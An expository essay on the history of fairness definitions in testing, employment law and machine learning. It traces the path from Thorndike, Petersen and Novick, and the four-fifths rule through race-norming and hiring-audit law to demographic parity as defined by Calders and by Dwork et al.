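Hunter and Schmidt conceded that they could not agree on a definition of fairness. Since they presumably agreed about the statistics, their disagreement is some evidence for their thesis that disputes over these definitions are ethical rather than statistical.

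### Petersen and Novick's argument for expected utility

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick wrote the lead article, a long critique of the existing rules. One of their main arguments was that several of the rules have a converse that seems equally reasonable but gives a different answer.

Thorndike's rule shows the problem. It requires selection rates proportional to the share of each group that would succeed. An equally natural rule would require rejection rates proportional to the share that would fail, and Thorndike gave no reason to count successes rather than failures. In the example pool, 69% of the minority and 50% of the majority would fail, and the college has to reject 400 people. To keep the rejection rates in the ratio 69 to 50, it would have to reject about 297 majority applicants and 103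 minority applicants, but the pool has only 100 minority applicants. Thorndike's rule admits 13 of them, while the converse rule would reject them all and still miss the required ratio. A procedure can satisfy both rules only if the groups have equal base rates, or if each group's selection rate equals its own base rate.

This argument does not work against parity, because equal selection rates always mean equal rejection rates. It does not work against the equal risk rule either because, as Camilli notes, a minimum chance of success and a maximum risk of failure lead to the same cutoffs.

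Equal opportunity has a converse, equal rejection rates among those who would fail, and the two together make up equalized odds. Petersen and Novick dismissed the combination, arguing that it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as an error, and the example pool supports them. Under the equal opportunity cutoffs, the college selects about 32% of those who would succeed and about 9% of those who would fail in each group, although the base rates are 31% and 50%.

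Petersen and Novick's broader complaint, which does apply to parity, was that each formula fixes a relationship between group rates without anyone having to say how much it matters to admit a person who succeeds or to reject one who would have. They proposed that the institution state these values directly and then choose the decisions with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of the possible results.

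In the simplest version, only passing or failing matters. Let p be an applicant's chance of success, B the benefit of admitting someone who succeeds rather than rejecting them, and L the loss from admitting someone who fails rather than rejecting them. The expected gain from admitting the applicant is

pB − (1 − p)L.

The college ranks applicants by this quantity and admits from the top until it runs out of places. If B and L are the same for both groups, the ranking depends only on p, and the method reduces to the equal risk rule. A college that values minority graduates more gives them a larger B. Novick and Petersen thought any result "that has the effect of equalizing opportunity or reducing disadvantage" should have a higher utility.

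Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, worked out the mathematics for institutions with and without a limit on places. The solution also allows for uncertainty in p, the probability of success. This matters for small groups, since a college with records of only 40 past minority students cannot estimate p precisely for that group.

Maximizing expected utility can produce parity if the college values minority successes sufficiently more than majority successes. In the example pool, the last minority applicant admitted under parity has a 46% chance of success and the last majority applicant a 69% chance. If failures involve no loss, the college must value a minority success about 1.5 times as much as a majority success to be indifferent between the two applicants. If the loss from a failure equals the value of a majority success, the ratio rises to almost 2.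 Some colleges might endorse these values, but a college can adopt parity as a rule without considering them.

This resembles Darlington's k, except that Darlington's method adds the same bonus for every minority student, including those who fail, whereas a larger B rewards only successful students. A college that wants more minority doctors, for example, has no reason to value admitting people who will not qualify.

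Camilli considers the utility approach clearly desirable but difficult to use, because people may disagree about the utilities. Such disagreement is a real obstacle for a public agency that must defend its decisions to applicants, but it seems a weaker reason to return to a formula. Choosing parity in this pool has the same effect as setting B for minority applicants at 1.5 or 2 times the majority's, and people who disagree about that number will also disagree about parity.

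### Do unequal averages show bias?

Many critics of testing had a shorter argument for equal selection rates. They took a difference in average scores between groups as proof that the test was biased, and concluded that an unbiased test would select the same share of each group.

The educational psychologist Arthur Jensen called this the "egalitarian fallacy" in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980). The inference works only if the groups are equal in whatever the test measures, which the critics had assumed without showing. Jensen was already notorious for suggesting that genetic differences might partly explain the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans, but his point here does not depend on what causes group differences. For example, groups that have attended worse schools may well know less mathematics, and would then score lower on an accurate mathematics test.

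Cole made the same point in a paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993). A tape measure that shows men are taller on average is not biased against women, and nobody expects native English speakers to match native Spanish speakers on a test of Spanish. In the same volume, the psychometrician Lloyd Bond distinguished bias from adverse impact, which exists whenever a difference in scores leads to decisions that harm a group. A test of upper-body strength for a job that requires it would select few women, which Bond regarded as adverse impact without bias. In its own analysis, the commission called average differences a "frequently used but unacceptable" definition of bias.

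Jensen argues successfully that unequal group averages do not prove a test is biased. His argument therefore counts against the zero-correlation criterion as a definition of test bias, but it is much weaker against demographic parity. A supporter of quotas can accept that the test is accurate and still hold that each group should receive its share of places, perhaps because they think unequal schooling was unjust.

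The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, reviewing Jensen's book in The New York Review of Books, accepted its conclusion that the tests were unbiased in the statistician's sense, but objected that "bias" means something different in ordinary speech. Statisticians call a test unbiased if a given score predicts the same performance for both groups. Most people who call a test biased mean that it puts a group at an unfair disadvantage, and evidence about regression lines does not show whether it does.

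Cole's paper in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights volume separates two conclusions someone might draw from lower average SAT scores among Black students. The first is that these students are, on average, less well prepared for college work today. Studies of how scores relate to grades can test that claim. The second is that they would do worse than white students even if both groups had received the same education. The scores cannot support this, because the two groups have not received the same education.

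A more technical reply to Jensen draws on Thorndike's point that the outcome measure may itself be biased. Suppose unfair grading accounts for the whole half-point gap in average outcomes in the example pool. Adding half a point to every minority outcome turns the pool into Cole's Case A, in which the regression rule, Thorndike's rule and equal opportunity all select 20% of each group. Parity would then involve no loss of performance, and the common cutoff would be the policy that wasted talent. If unfair grading accounts for only part of the gap, the best policy by any of these rules lies between parity and the common cutoff.

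Women's SAT scores show how hard it can be to judge an outcome measure. At the time of Cole's paper, women averaged 40 to 50 points below men in mathematics and about 10 points below in the verbal section, on scales that span 600 points, yet they earned higher average grades in college. Cole pointed out that more women took humanities and social science courses, where professors gave more high grades, while more men took courses such as calculus and physics, where high grades were rarer. The same grade average could therefore represent different achievements. This flaw in the outcome measure made the test seem to understate women's ability more than it did, so doubts about an outcome measure do not always favor the lower-scoring group.

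Jensen's argument would have a gap even if the grades were sound. Equal regression lines do not establish that a test measures the same ability equally well in both groups, though psychologists have often treated them as evidence that it does. The groups in the example pool share a regression line, but among applicants who will achieve the same outcome, the minority average on the test is three quarters of a point lower. If the outcome were a perfect measure of ability, the test would understate the ability of minority applicants even though its predictions were unbiased.

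The loss from parity is therefore uncertain whenever the outcome measure is in doubt, and an estimate of that loss based on recorded grades could be too high or too low. None of this establishes that a particular test or set of grades is biased.

### The end of the debate

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of fair testing seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 special issue. They attribute this largely to the number of competing definitions, which gave testers no clear reason to prefer one. Several leading participants had also concluded that the definitions distracted from a question of policy. Novick and Petersen thought the real task was to "find some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". Linn wrote, also in 1976, that each model contained values, that researchers should deal with those values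 explicitly, and that psychometricians had no special authority to choose them.

Testers meanwhile took up the more manageable problem of finding individual questions that worked differently across groups, rather than judging whether a whole test was fair. The method, which became known as differential item functioning, compares people from different groups who have the same total score. If one group still answers a particular question correctly much less often, the publisher reviews the question and may drop it. The method needs only the test results that the publisher already has, not college grades or job ratings. However, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights observed that it cannot detect a bias that runs through the whole test, because it matches people by their total score on that same test. Selection rates can also be very unequal even when every question passes the check.

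In *The New Faces of Fairness* (2001), Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the early research "ultimately disappointing". They concluded that three decades of work had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair, and that the profession and the public often had different ideas of what fairness meant. Their assessment seems right about the search for a single formula, but a little harsh on Petersen and Novick, who had argued in 1976 that the search was a mistake.

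## Equal selection rates in employment testing and US law

While psychologists were looking for a definition of a fair test, American courts and agencies treated unequal selection rates as a reason to examine a test. Federal law has never defined fairness as equal rates. An employer whose test selects one group at a much lower rate than another may have to show that the test is relevant to the job. If the employer can show this, it may usually keep the test, even if the gap is large.

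### Griggs and the burden of proof

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect, the company began requiring applicants for its better jobs to pass two aptitude tests. It also required a high school diploma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court noted that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

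Duke Power had not studied whether its two requirements predicted job performance, and employees who had met neither were doing their jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers only intentional discrimination.

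Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that opposes this kind of liability. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Then the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

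The first step requires more than a count of workers by race. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that they held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others. The Court required them to identify the hiring practice that had caused this imbalance, because employers who faced lawsuits over numbers alone might adopt quotas to protect themselves.

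Suppose an employer fills 100 jobs from Cole's pool of 500 by hiring the top scorers. It hires 4.4% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority applicants, a difference easily large enough to meet the first step. But the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance in each group, so the employer could probably justify using it at the second step. That step depends on the relationship between score and performance, which demographic parity leaves out.

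Parity in the final result does not protect an employer either. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor in a state agency to pass a written test first. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help those who had failed.

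### The four-fifths rule

The justices in *Griggs* did not set a threshold for the gap in selection rates. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other agencies, generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a company hires 30% of the men who apply, for example, a rate for women below 24% would fall under this threshold. A low ratio is not itself a violation, but the employer then needs evidence that the procedure is valid, such as a study showing that scores predict job performance.

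In the example pool, the ratio of hiring rates under a common cutoff is below 0.2. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to hire about 17 minority and 83 majority applicants. Cole's equal opportunity rule gives a ratio of 0.78, just below that threshold.

A test on which two groups differ by one standard deviation is likely to fail the four-fifths rule unless the test is very easy to pass. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a common cutoff brings the ratio of their pass rates to 0.8 only when about 96% of the higher-scoring group and 77% of the lower-scoring group pass.

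The rule also does not account for the number of applicants, although the Guidelines make an exception for small numbers. The EEOC's 1979 supplement, *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation*, gives the example of an employer who hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher.

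A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference. An employer who drew 19 names at random from these 100 applicants would pick three or fewer Black applicants about 44% of the time. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that group membership affected selection, and the agencies said they would not assume adverse impact from such numbers alone.

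With large samples the disagreement can go the other way:

| Hired | Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 80 white, 3 of 20 Black | 20%, 15% | 0.75 | Fails | Chance easily explains the gap |
| 2,500 of 5,000 men, 2,250 of 5,000 women | 50%, 45% | 0.90 | Passes | Chance almost certainly does not |

The gap in the second row is five times its standard error. In 1977 the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

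*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* shows that both kinds of error are common. For instance, if two groups of 20 people have the same 50% chance of passing a test, the rule will indicate adverse impact against one of them about 46% of the time. If their chances are 50% and 35%, it will indicate no adverse impact about 31% of the time. A significance test handles small samples better, but with enough applicants, even gaps too small to matter will be statistically significant. The Guidelines accordingly allow gaps smaller than the rule's threshold to count as adverse impact when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

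Courts have not treated the four-fifths rule as binding. Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of Black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive. The ratio of Black to white pass rates was 0.99, above the rule's 0.8 threshold. A federal appeals court nevertheless held in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that the officers had shown a disparate impact, because chance could hardly explain the gap. If the court had applied the four-fifths rule, the result would have depended on whether it compared pass rates or failure rates, a choice that looked like a technicality in the pretrial release example.

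Software developers often treat a ratio of 0.8 between groups' selection rates as proof that a hiring tool complies with the law. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim object that the four-fifths rule is a crude guide to which practices need a closer look, not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They see further problems in building a tool to meet a parity target, including the opportunity to game the target. A tool that selected applicants at random, regardless of their qualifications, would have a ratio near 1 in any large sample.

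### Race-norming

Employers once had an easy way to keep a test and still hire at equal rates. From 1981, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers through state offices, promoted this method for its General Aptitude Test Battery. Participating offices converted each person's score into a percentile among Black people, among Hispanic people or among everyone else, depending on the person's group, and referred those with the highest percentiles. Psychologists called this within-group scoring, and it became widely known as race-norming.

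To see why it produces parity, let F_a(x) be the share of group a that scores x or less. A member of group a who scores x receives the converted score U = F_a(x). If there are no ties, a share u of each group has a converted score of u or less, whatever the original scores looked like. Hence

P(U > u | A = a) = 1 − u, for every group a.

The right-hand side does not depend on the group, so the converted score is independent of group membership. An employer who ranks everyone by U and hires from the top applies a single cutoff to U, so they select the same share of every group.

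In the example pool, a minority applicant who scores −0.16 and a majority applicant who scores 0.84 are each at the 80th percentile of their group. Hiring the top 100 by percentile means hiring the 20 minority and 80 majority applicants above these scores. Adding one point to every minority score has the same effect here, but percentiles would equalize selection rates even if the two distributions differed in spread or shape.

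The proof assumes that the percentiles are calculated from the people who apply. The Employment Service used standard conversion tables instead, so parity was only approximate. Suppose the table for the minority came from test-takers who averaged −1.2, while the minority applicants averaged −1. Hiring the top 100 by converted score would then select about 25% of the minority and 19% of the majority. Employers also chose among the people referred to them, so equal referral rates did not guarantee equal hiring rates.

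### What race-norming cost

In a 1984 review of ways to predict job performance, John Hunter and Ronda Hunter estimated that selecting entry-level federal workers by ability would be worth $15.61 billion a year. They estimated that hiring by ability within quotas would reduce this value by about 5%, while setting a low pass mark and treating everyone above it as equal would reduce it by 83%.

Both figures are plausible, because the example pool gives similar ones. In that pool, moving from the common cutoff to parity loses about 6% of the test's gain in average performance over a lottery. If the employer instead lowers a common pass mark until the test meets the four-fifths rule, and then chooses at random among those who pass, it loses about 88% of the gain, because nearly everyone passes. An employer who must narrow the gap therefore loses much less by ranking people within groups than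 by no longer ranking them.

These percentages do not depend on how well the test predicts performance, as long as the groups share a regression line, because a steeper line raises the gain from ordinary ranking and the gain from parity in the same proportion. The percentages change with the relative sizes of the groups. If the two groups in the pool were equally large and the employer still hired one applicant in five, the gain would be about 11% smaller under parity than under ordinary ranking.

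In 1986 the Justice Department objected that race-norming discriminated against white applicants, and the dispute led to a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's report, *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, put the test's correlation with job performance at about 0.3, well below Hunter's estimates. It recommended keeping adjusted scores. The committee argued that because the test predicted performance so weakly, minority workers who could do the job well were more likely to miss a referral than equally capable majority workers.

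This is essentially Cole's argument for equal opportunity, and it would justify something slightly short of parity. The committee described a "performance-based" adjustment that amounts to Darlington's definition (3), equal average scores for people who perform equally well. If the groups share a regression line and the test's correlation with performance within each group is r, the adjustment closes a fraction 1 − r² of the gap in scores. That fraction is 75% in the example pool and 91% for a test with a correlation of 0.3, so the committee's argument supports an adjustment close to race-norming.

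Linda Gottfredson, who studied the role of intelligence in employment, thought the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific finding. In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), she argued that the errors the committee described come from scoring low on an imperfect test, whatever the applicant's race. A low-scoring white applicant who would have done the job well suffers the same error but gets no adjustment. Gottfredson was right that statistics alone cannot justify helping one of these applicants and not the other. But her preference for unadjusted scores also requires a value judgment, because it puts the job performance an employer can expect from its hires ahead of equal chances for capable workers.

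### The ban and its limits

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice. Employers and referral agencies may no longer "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers all three ways of getting parity from the test in the example pool: adding points to minority scores, setting separate cutoffs and converting scores to percentiles within groups. The Act also preserved disparate-impact claims, so employers still faced legal pressure to reduce gaps in selection rates but could no longer use the most direct way to do it.

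An employer can still change the test. After litigation over earlier police examinations, Nassau County in New York gave applicants an exam with 25 parts and scored only nine of them. It chose those nine partly to reduce the gap between groups. A federal appeals court allowed this in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), reasoning that the county had scored everyone the same way.

Changing the rules after people have taken a test is much riskier. In New Haven, Connecticut, 58% of white firefighters passed an exam for promotion to lieutenant, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic firefighters. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor. The Court held that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact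 case before it could discard the results, and that a gap in pass rates was not enough.

The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer therefore has more freedom to address a gap it expects than one it discovers in the results.

### Bias audits for hiring software

The EEOC applied the older rules to hiring software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on adverse impact from artificial intelligence. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, but courts can still apply Title VII to software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to bring disparate-impact claims against a company that supplies screening tools, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

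New York City went further by requiring employers to publish audit results for automated employment decision tools. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and reports each group's impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, though potential plaintiffs could use that figure as evidence.

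Many tools only give scores and leave the decision to a recruiter. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can make a selective employer look better than it is. In the example pool, about 21% of the minority and 57% of the majority score above the overall median, so the published impact ratio would be 0.36. The ratio of the groups' hiring rates under a common cutoff is about half that.

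The audit also leaves out the second step of a Title VII case, since the auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the most important question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026).

Compliance seems to have been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have used no covered tool, because the city's definition is narrow and leaves employers to judge whether their tools meet it. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's own review had found one.

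### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. An executive order cannot repeal part of Title VII, but it can change how agencies enforce the law. In September 2025, the EEOC instructed its staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact, leaving the workers to bring their own lawsuits.

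The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further in its opinion of June 9, 2026, concluding that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to even out the numbers. Because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate this way, the office reasoned, the government may not push employers to do so either. On this view, disparate impact is acceptable only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. The office drew on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court had read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act.

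The office would therefore make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. Workers would need strong proof that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office considers aptitude tests and high school diplomas "presumptively job-related".

Duke Power lost *Griggs* over those two requirements. The office suggests that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and ruled against the company anyway. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the enforcement agencies also criticized the office for relying on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and for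 ignoring how the majority had reconciled the two parts of Title VII.

The office's concern about quotas is harder to dismiss. If applicant groups differ by one standard deviation on a good test, an employer cannot meet the four-fifths rule by hiring strictly in order of score. Validation studies cost money, so some employers will prefer to adjust their numbers quietly. However, the Guidelines let employers defend a large gap in selection rates by showing that the test predicts performance. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology made a similar argument in SIOP (2025), a policy brief against rescinding the Guidelines. It warned that without a common standard for validating tests, "merit" could come to mean whatever an individual manager thinks it is.

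Agencies have acted on the opinion at different speeds. OPM, the federal personnel office, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. On June 29 the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. As the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) explains, employers can no longer defend new plans by citing good-faith reliance on those guidelines. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

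The Guidelines have lasted longer than these announcements suggest. By October 2026 the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Even if one does, workers will still be able to sue over disparate impact under Title VII, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The opinion of June 9 does not bind the courts that will hear those suits.

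### Measuring parity and enforcing it

Federal policy on data collection is now inconsistent. Under the Guidelines, employers are to keep records that show the effect of their selection procedures by race and sex. On June 24, 2026, two weeks after the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unconstitutional, White House regulatory officials renewed approval for this record-keeping until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

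A month later, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers list their workers by race, sex and type of job. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the agency's stated reasons include the possibility that collecting the data promotes discrimination. These reports cover people who already have jobs, so they cannot show selection rates, which an auditor must calculate using records of who applied.

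An employer who keeps those records may find that its test selects Black applicants at 60% of the white rate. The employer is not allowed to respond with separate cutoffs or within-group scores. If it does nothing and cannot show that the test is job-related, rejected applicants may sue for disparate impact. The Guidelines recommend studying whether the test predicts performance and looking for another procedure that works as well with a smaller gap. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, it would be legally doubtful for an employer to seek another procedure because of the gap.

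Developers of hiring software face the same problem when they use group data to build a model. Comparing several equally accurate models before anyone applies, and offering the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, resembles what the court allowed in Nassau County. If the developer instead gives the finished model a different cutoff for each group, that is what Congress banned in 1991. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the intermediate case, in which a model learns from data on race but scores every applicant by one formula.

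## The return of parity in classification and the definition of Dwork et al.

A program that learns from past decisions will usually repeat them. If a firm's managers preferred men to equally qualified women, a classifier trained on the firm's hiring records will learn the same preference. Researchers in data mining, who study how programs find patterns in large datasets, began to publish remedies around 2009, more than thirty years after psychologists largely stopped proposing definitions of a fair test.

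One early example is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a workshop paper by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy. They set the task of finding an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, such as sex. For yes-or-no predictions, this independence is demographic parity. Calders and Sicco Verwer kept the same requirement in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), which adapts naive Bayes, a simple and widely used type of classifier, to satisfy it.

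Calders and Verwer had the law in mind and warned that companies that applied machine learning naively would face "huge fines". This overstates the risk under American employment law, which lets an employer keep a test with very unequal selection rates if the test is relevant to the job.

Their better argument was that the label to be predicted was often itself a past decision, such as whether a manager had hired someone. A college that studied its admissions test could at least compare scores with the grades that students later earned. The data miners' problem is a more extreme version of Thorndike's worry about biased grades, and it is a good reason to prefer a criterion that leaves out the outcome Y.

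Unequal labels do not show that unbiased decisions would have been independent of sex or race. Jensen's objection to inferring bias from unequal average scores applies equally to inferring it from unequal labels.

### Two literatures and several names

In December 2011, Kamiran and Calders published a fuller account of what they called discrimination-aware classification, describing three scenarios in which the problem arises and the relevant laws. *Fairness Through Awareness*, a theoretical computer science paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) dated November 30, gave parity a general definition and argued against relying on it. Most people date the paper to 2012, when it appeared in conference proceedings.

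The 2011 version has 22 references. They include John Rawls on justice and Peyton Young on equity, but not Cleary, Thorndike, Darlington, Cole or any other tester. They also omit the data miners, although Calders and his co-authors had been publishing on the same condition for two years. Hutchinson and Mitchell made the link to the testers in 2019, when they matched Darlington's fourth definition to demographic parity and cited Dwork et al. as the modern source. They also noticed that the work since 2011 had followed much the same course as the work of 1966 to 1976, from formal definitions to proofs that the definitions conflict and then to doubts about definitions in general.

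In 2012, *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* called the field "fairness-aware" and avoided the word "discrimination" because data miners often use it to mean classification. A 2013 chapter, *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models*, called for predictions uncorrelated with a sensitive attribute. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, this is equivalent to parity, so Darlington's equation had reappeared without being attributed to him.

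Dwork et al. called the criterion "statistical parity" or "group fairness". The name "demographic parity" seems to have spread after 2016, when Hardt, a co-author of *Fairness Through Awareness*, used it in a paper with Price and Srebro that proposed equalized odds as a replacement. It never completely replaced the older name, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) still uses "statistical parity", listing "equal acceptance rate" and "benchmarking" among the alternatives. It also describes the related Calders-Verwer score. The 2010 paper has kept its reputation among data miners, and it received a Test of Time Award in September 2020, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

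### Definition 3.1

Dwork et al. were thinking about online advertising. In August 2010 the Wall Street Journal had reported on a tracking network called [x+1], which used data on people's browsing, location and shopping to assign each person to one of 66 categories. One category, "White Picket Fences", covered households with children, some college education and a median income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used the categories to decide which credit card to show a first-time visitor to its website. Such a system can steer members of a minority toward worse cards without rejecting anybody, so a definition limited to yes-or-no decisions would not cover this harm.

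Their definition therefore allows any number of possible results. It also allows the procedure to use chance, so that each person has a probability of receiving each result. For a group S, let P_S(a) be the average probability that its members receive result a. In a large group this is nearly the same as the share who receive it. The statistical distance between groups S and T is

distance(S, T) = ½ Σ |P_S(a) − P_T(a)|,

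where the sum runs over all possible results. Definition 3.1 says that a procedure satisfies statistical parity between S and T "up to bias ε" if this distance is at most ε. Exact parity is the case in which ε is 0.

Suppose a bank shows each visitor a premium card, a standard card or no offer:

| Result | Group S | Group T | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium card | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
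| Standard card | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| No offer | 30% | 25% | +5 points |

Ignoring signs, the differences add up to 20 points. Half of that is 10, so the bank has parity up to a bias of 0.10. The formula halves the sum because anyone who moves from one result to another is counted twice, once in the result they leave and once in the result they join. The bank would have to change the results of 10 in every 100 members of S to make the two groups' distributions match.

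When there are only two possible outcomes, the distance is the difference between the groups' selection rates. Under the common cutoff in Cole's pool, it is 0.194.

The distance does not depend on which results are better. Suppose the bank instead showed the standard card to 45% of group S and nothing to 35%, and still showed the premium card to 20%. The distance would again be 0.10, but the members of S who missed the premium card would now see no card. Someone auditing credit tiers or medical triage with this definition needs to look at the rate for each result as well as the distance.

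### What a result reveals about membership

Dwork et al. saw two attractions in parity, which they set out as Proposition 3.1. The first, which follows directly from the definition, is that the two groups' chances of receiving any result, or any set of results, differ by at most ε. In the table, 70% of S and 75% of T see some card, a gap of 5 points, within the limit of 10.

The second attraction is that a person's result gives no information about which group the person belongs to. Dwork et al. cared about this because deleting group membership from the data does not hide it. They cite a study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men. They call such clues redundant encodings. A rule against using sex or race leaves these clues in the data, whereas exact parity prevents them from revealing group membership through the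 final result, however the procedure arrived at it.

The proposition expresses this second property as an inequality. For any set of results O,

|P(S | O) − P(T | O)| ≤ ε.

In words, among people who receive a result in O, the shares belonging to S and to T differ by at most ε. As printed, this is not true in general. In Cole's pool, under exact parity (ε = 0), the college admits 20 minority and 80 majority applicants, so the two groups' shares of the admitted students differ by 0.6.

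The inequality also fails when the groups are the same size. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have selection rates of 2% and 1%. The distance is 0.01, so by Definition 3.1 the procedure is very close to parity. But it selects 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second, so the odds that a selected person belongs to the first group are two to one. The groups' shares of the selected people differ by 1/3, not by 0.01.

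Bayes' rule gives the correct relationship:

P(S | O) / P(T | O) = [P(S) / P(T)] × [P(O | S) / P(O | T)].

Seeing the result multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two groups' rates. Under exact parity this ratio is 1, so the odds do not change and the intuition in Dwork et al. is right. Under approximate parity the ratio can still be far from 1, as in this example.

The leak is small on average. Someone who guesses that every selected person belongs to the first group and every rejected person to the second is right about 1,010 of the 2,000 people, or 50.5%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. But nearly all of the information concerns the 30 people who were selected. In advertising, these are the small share of people who see or click on a given advertisement, and their privacy is at stake.

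The mistake is easy to repair, because the same paper defines a second distance that uses ratios. It is the largest value, over all results, of the logarithm of the ratio of the higher rate to the lower. If this distance is at most ε, seeing a result changes the odds of membership by a factor of at most e^ε. In the example it is log 2, or about 0.69, which correctly indicates a large leak. Dwork et al. use this distance elsewhere, but not in Definition 3.1. The ratio distance seems the better choice for anyone who wants parity mainly to hide membership.

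### Three ways to satisfy parity unfairly

Dwork et al. then give three examples in which a procedure satisfies parity but treats individuals in a way they call "blatantly unfair".

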